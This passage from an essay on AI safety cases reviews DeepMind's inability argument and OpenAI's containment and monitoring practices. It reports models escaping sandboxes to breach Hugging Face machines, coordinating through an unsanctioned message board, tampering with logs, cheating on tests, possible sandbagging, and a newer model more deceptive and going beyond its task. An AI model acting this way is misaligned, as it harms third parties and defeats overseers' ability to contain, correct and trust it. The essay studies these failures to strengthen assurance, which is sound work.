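The second step can hold even if the assessor is wrong about one ability, because the model is harmless if it lacks either. If she were 90 per cent confident that it lacks each one, and the two judgements were independent, she could be 99 per cent confident in this step. But the conclusion also depends on the first step, that severe harm requires both abilities. If she were only 90 per cent confident in that, her overall confidence would be about 89 per cent.

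The reviewers focused much of their criticism on that first step. They pointed to the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers, and to the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes in 2012 because of bad code. Neither failure required stealth. The examples are useful but imperfect, because both were accidents, while DeepMind's case concerns deliberate harm, and Knight's loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold the reviewers used for severe harm. Still, a model with the right access might need only one bad change to cause serious damage.

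The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

DeepMind itself listed some defeaters and said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers therefore assumed that DeepMind considered the remaining risks acceptable, but they found no estimate of those risks and no reason to accept them. They also found no analysis of how much confidence the main claim needed or had.

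They didn't supply the missing figure because they judged that the argument still had unanswered defeaters, so under Assurance 2.0 it was too early to give one. They also declined to publish numbers for the strength of the test evidence because the estimates would be highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues may have held DeepMind's safety case to a stricter standard than the company intended. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or published it as research, and they judged it as if it supported a decision. Bloomfield also co-invented Assurance 2.0, and some of the faults they found were departures from its usual notation. The reviewers praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

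### A containment claim that failed

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from the internet and from the rest of the company's systems. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, it had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' true abilities. The argument for safety therefore depended heavily on the claim that the sandboxes would contain the models.

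Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the models had done. Two came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, reports that about 1,200 copies of the models ran as autonomous agents in separate sandboxes but used an unsanctioned message board.

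OpenAI acknowledged in its own summary that the models had exploited vulnerabilities in infrastructure shared by the 1,200 sandboxes, so the sandboxes did not provide 1,200 separate layers of protection. The four channels at Sizewell B had a similar limitation because they all ran the same software.

The company also had a warning more than six weeks before the intrusion. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that models under test had reached the internet by 26 May and that an internal team had noticed. An assessor told of this would have had to sharply reduce her confidence in containment.

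Monitoring could have been a fallback, but OpenAI had focused it on training runs and on models its employees were using, which it considered the riskiest work. It had therefore put less monitoring into tests where it had deliberately removed other safeguards.

OpenAI later expanded its monitoring and replayed the recorded activity. In the replay, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the models breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is encouraging, but engineers have an advantage when they design a monitor already knowing what happened.

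A second escape in September was a better test of the fallback. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, but this time the fallback worked. One success is weak evidence that the fallback will work in the next escape, especially if the next model is better at hiding what it does.

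### OpenAI's proposal for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model receives rewards for completing tasks well. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star".

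The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures:

- **Alignment training** should make the model less inclined to misbehave. Developers would clean up the training tasks, penalise attempts to cheat, and track whether the model recognises when it is being tested.
- **Containment** should keep the model inside its sandbox. Developers would use partly trained versions of the model to look for gaps, and keep records that nobody can alter.
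- **Monitoring** should catch whatever gets through. An alert would call a person on duty and automatically pause the run.

These measures could support a chain of fallback claims. The primary claim would be that the model doesn't try to escape, and the fallbacks would be that it can't get out and that people would stop it before it did much harm. The guidelines don't cover models that employees or customers are already using.

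In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases as a process. The company relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. An assessor would therefore need to reassess confidence in each measure at each stage, even if all three stayed in place.

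The proposal also includes approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a procedure for recording dissent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these guidelines would be a great improvement, but doubts that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system. He wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This matters for a chain because a blocked escape shows that the primary claim was false. A company that records only successful escapes would remain too confident in that claim.

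### One cause, several false claims

OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face intrusion mainly as a security problem. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models using misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. This tendency made the claim about the models' behaviour false and led the models to test the containment. Greenblatt reports that they also tried to tamper with logs while cheating on the test, so the same tendency could have damaged the evidence that monitors and investigators rely on.

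A capable model trying to finish a task might look for the weakest safeguard, unlike an unforeseen leak in a plant with a shutdown system. Testers who try 459 typical break-ins may therefore learn little about the one route the model would take.

A model that recognises tests could undermine both the inability claim, by hiding an ability, and the trustworthiness claim, by behaving well only while people were watching. If it also left its intentions out of its written reasoning, monitors would have less to detect.

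Suppose an assessor has 90 per cent conditional confidence in each of three claims, which leaves a one in 1,000 chance that all three are false. She then decides there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is of this kind, and that all three claims would be false if it were. With an outer bound of 1, her bound rises from about 0.001 to about 0.021, even if the bounds of the three claims are all zero.

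OpenAI drew a related lesson from the July incident, that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be robust and independent of one another. Using separate equipment and teams helps, but it can't make the controls completely independent, because they all have to deal with the same model.

### Records that go out of date

AI developers change their models every few months, so a model's safety record soon stops applying. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work for very long periods. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, where earlier models had stopped. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests and added monitoring.

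When OpenAI published that account on 20 July, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of renewed internal use. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier, happened during tests with different conditions and fewer safeguards. The good record in internal use had given little assurance about those tests.

A car maker that counts the old version's miles as evidence that an update is safe assumes that the update is probably no more dangerous. This assumption is doubtful for frontier models. In September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's account of an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, the newer model did worse on alignment tests. It was more deceptive about its own actions and more likely to go beyond its task without permission.

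Inability claims stop being true even sooner. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues observe that developers are trying to give their models many of the abilities whose absence the DeepMind case relies on, because those abilities also make products more useful. They recommend that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI called on 30 November for industry-wide limits on AI capability that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards were sufficient. The first limit would depend on whether developers could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This would at least make them re-examine one fallback claim before building a system that might invalidate it.

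### Borrowing from older industries

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises existing work on AI safety cases and argues for established methods of safety assurance. The reviewers of the DeepMind case make a similar argument. They note that in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, testing the product is never enough, and developers must also show that their process and organisation are sound. They cite a 2025 paper by Bloomfield and Rushby to support the view that behavioural tests of a black box can't justify a high-risk decision on their own.

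Parts of OpenAI's proposal, including reviews of training data and named people who must approve a run, already look like the production excellence leg in British nuclear safety cases. Independent checking is much less extensive than it was at Sizewell B, where it took about as much effort as developing the software. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, and the outside investigators of the July incident had six days.

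OpenAI doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of DO-178C, the standard aircraft manufacturers can use to determine how much work their software needs, so developers have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

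The safety record of a borrowed process also doesn't carry over to AI. Aviation has evidence from decades of flights, but nobody has comparable evidence that reviewing a training data set makes a frontier model safer by any particular factor. Some rules transfer more easily because they don't depend on that evidence. For example, OpenAI's conclusion that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone is close to aviation's rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

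AI safety cases have been slower to adopt numerical estimates of risk. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published sketches of safety cases and wrote that the conclusion would ideally be a bound on the probability of catastrophe, but they didn't give one. Anthropic later wrote a full report on the risk from misalignment. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker recalls that the report's reviewers disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was "very low".

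Neither that verdict nor DeepMind's case includes a probability that its main claim is false. The 99.3 per cent in the cyber-misuse study is a target for each component, and nobody has shown that a real model's safety case meets it. A reader of the Anthropic verdict can't tell whether "very low" means one in a thousand or one in a million, or how much worse the risk could be if the reviewers are wrong.
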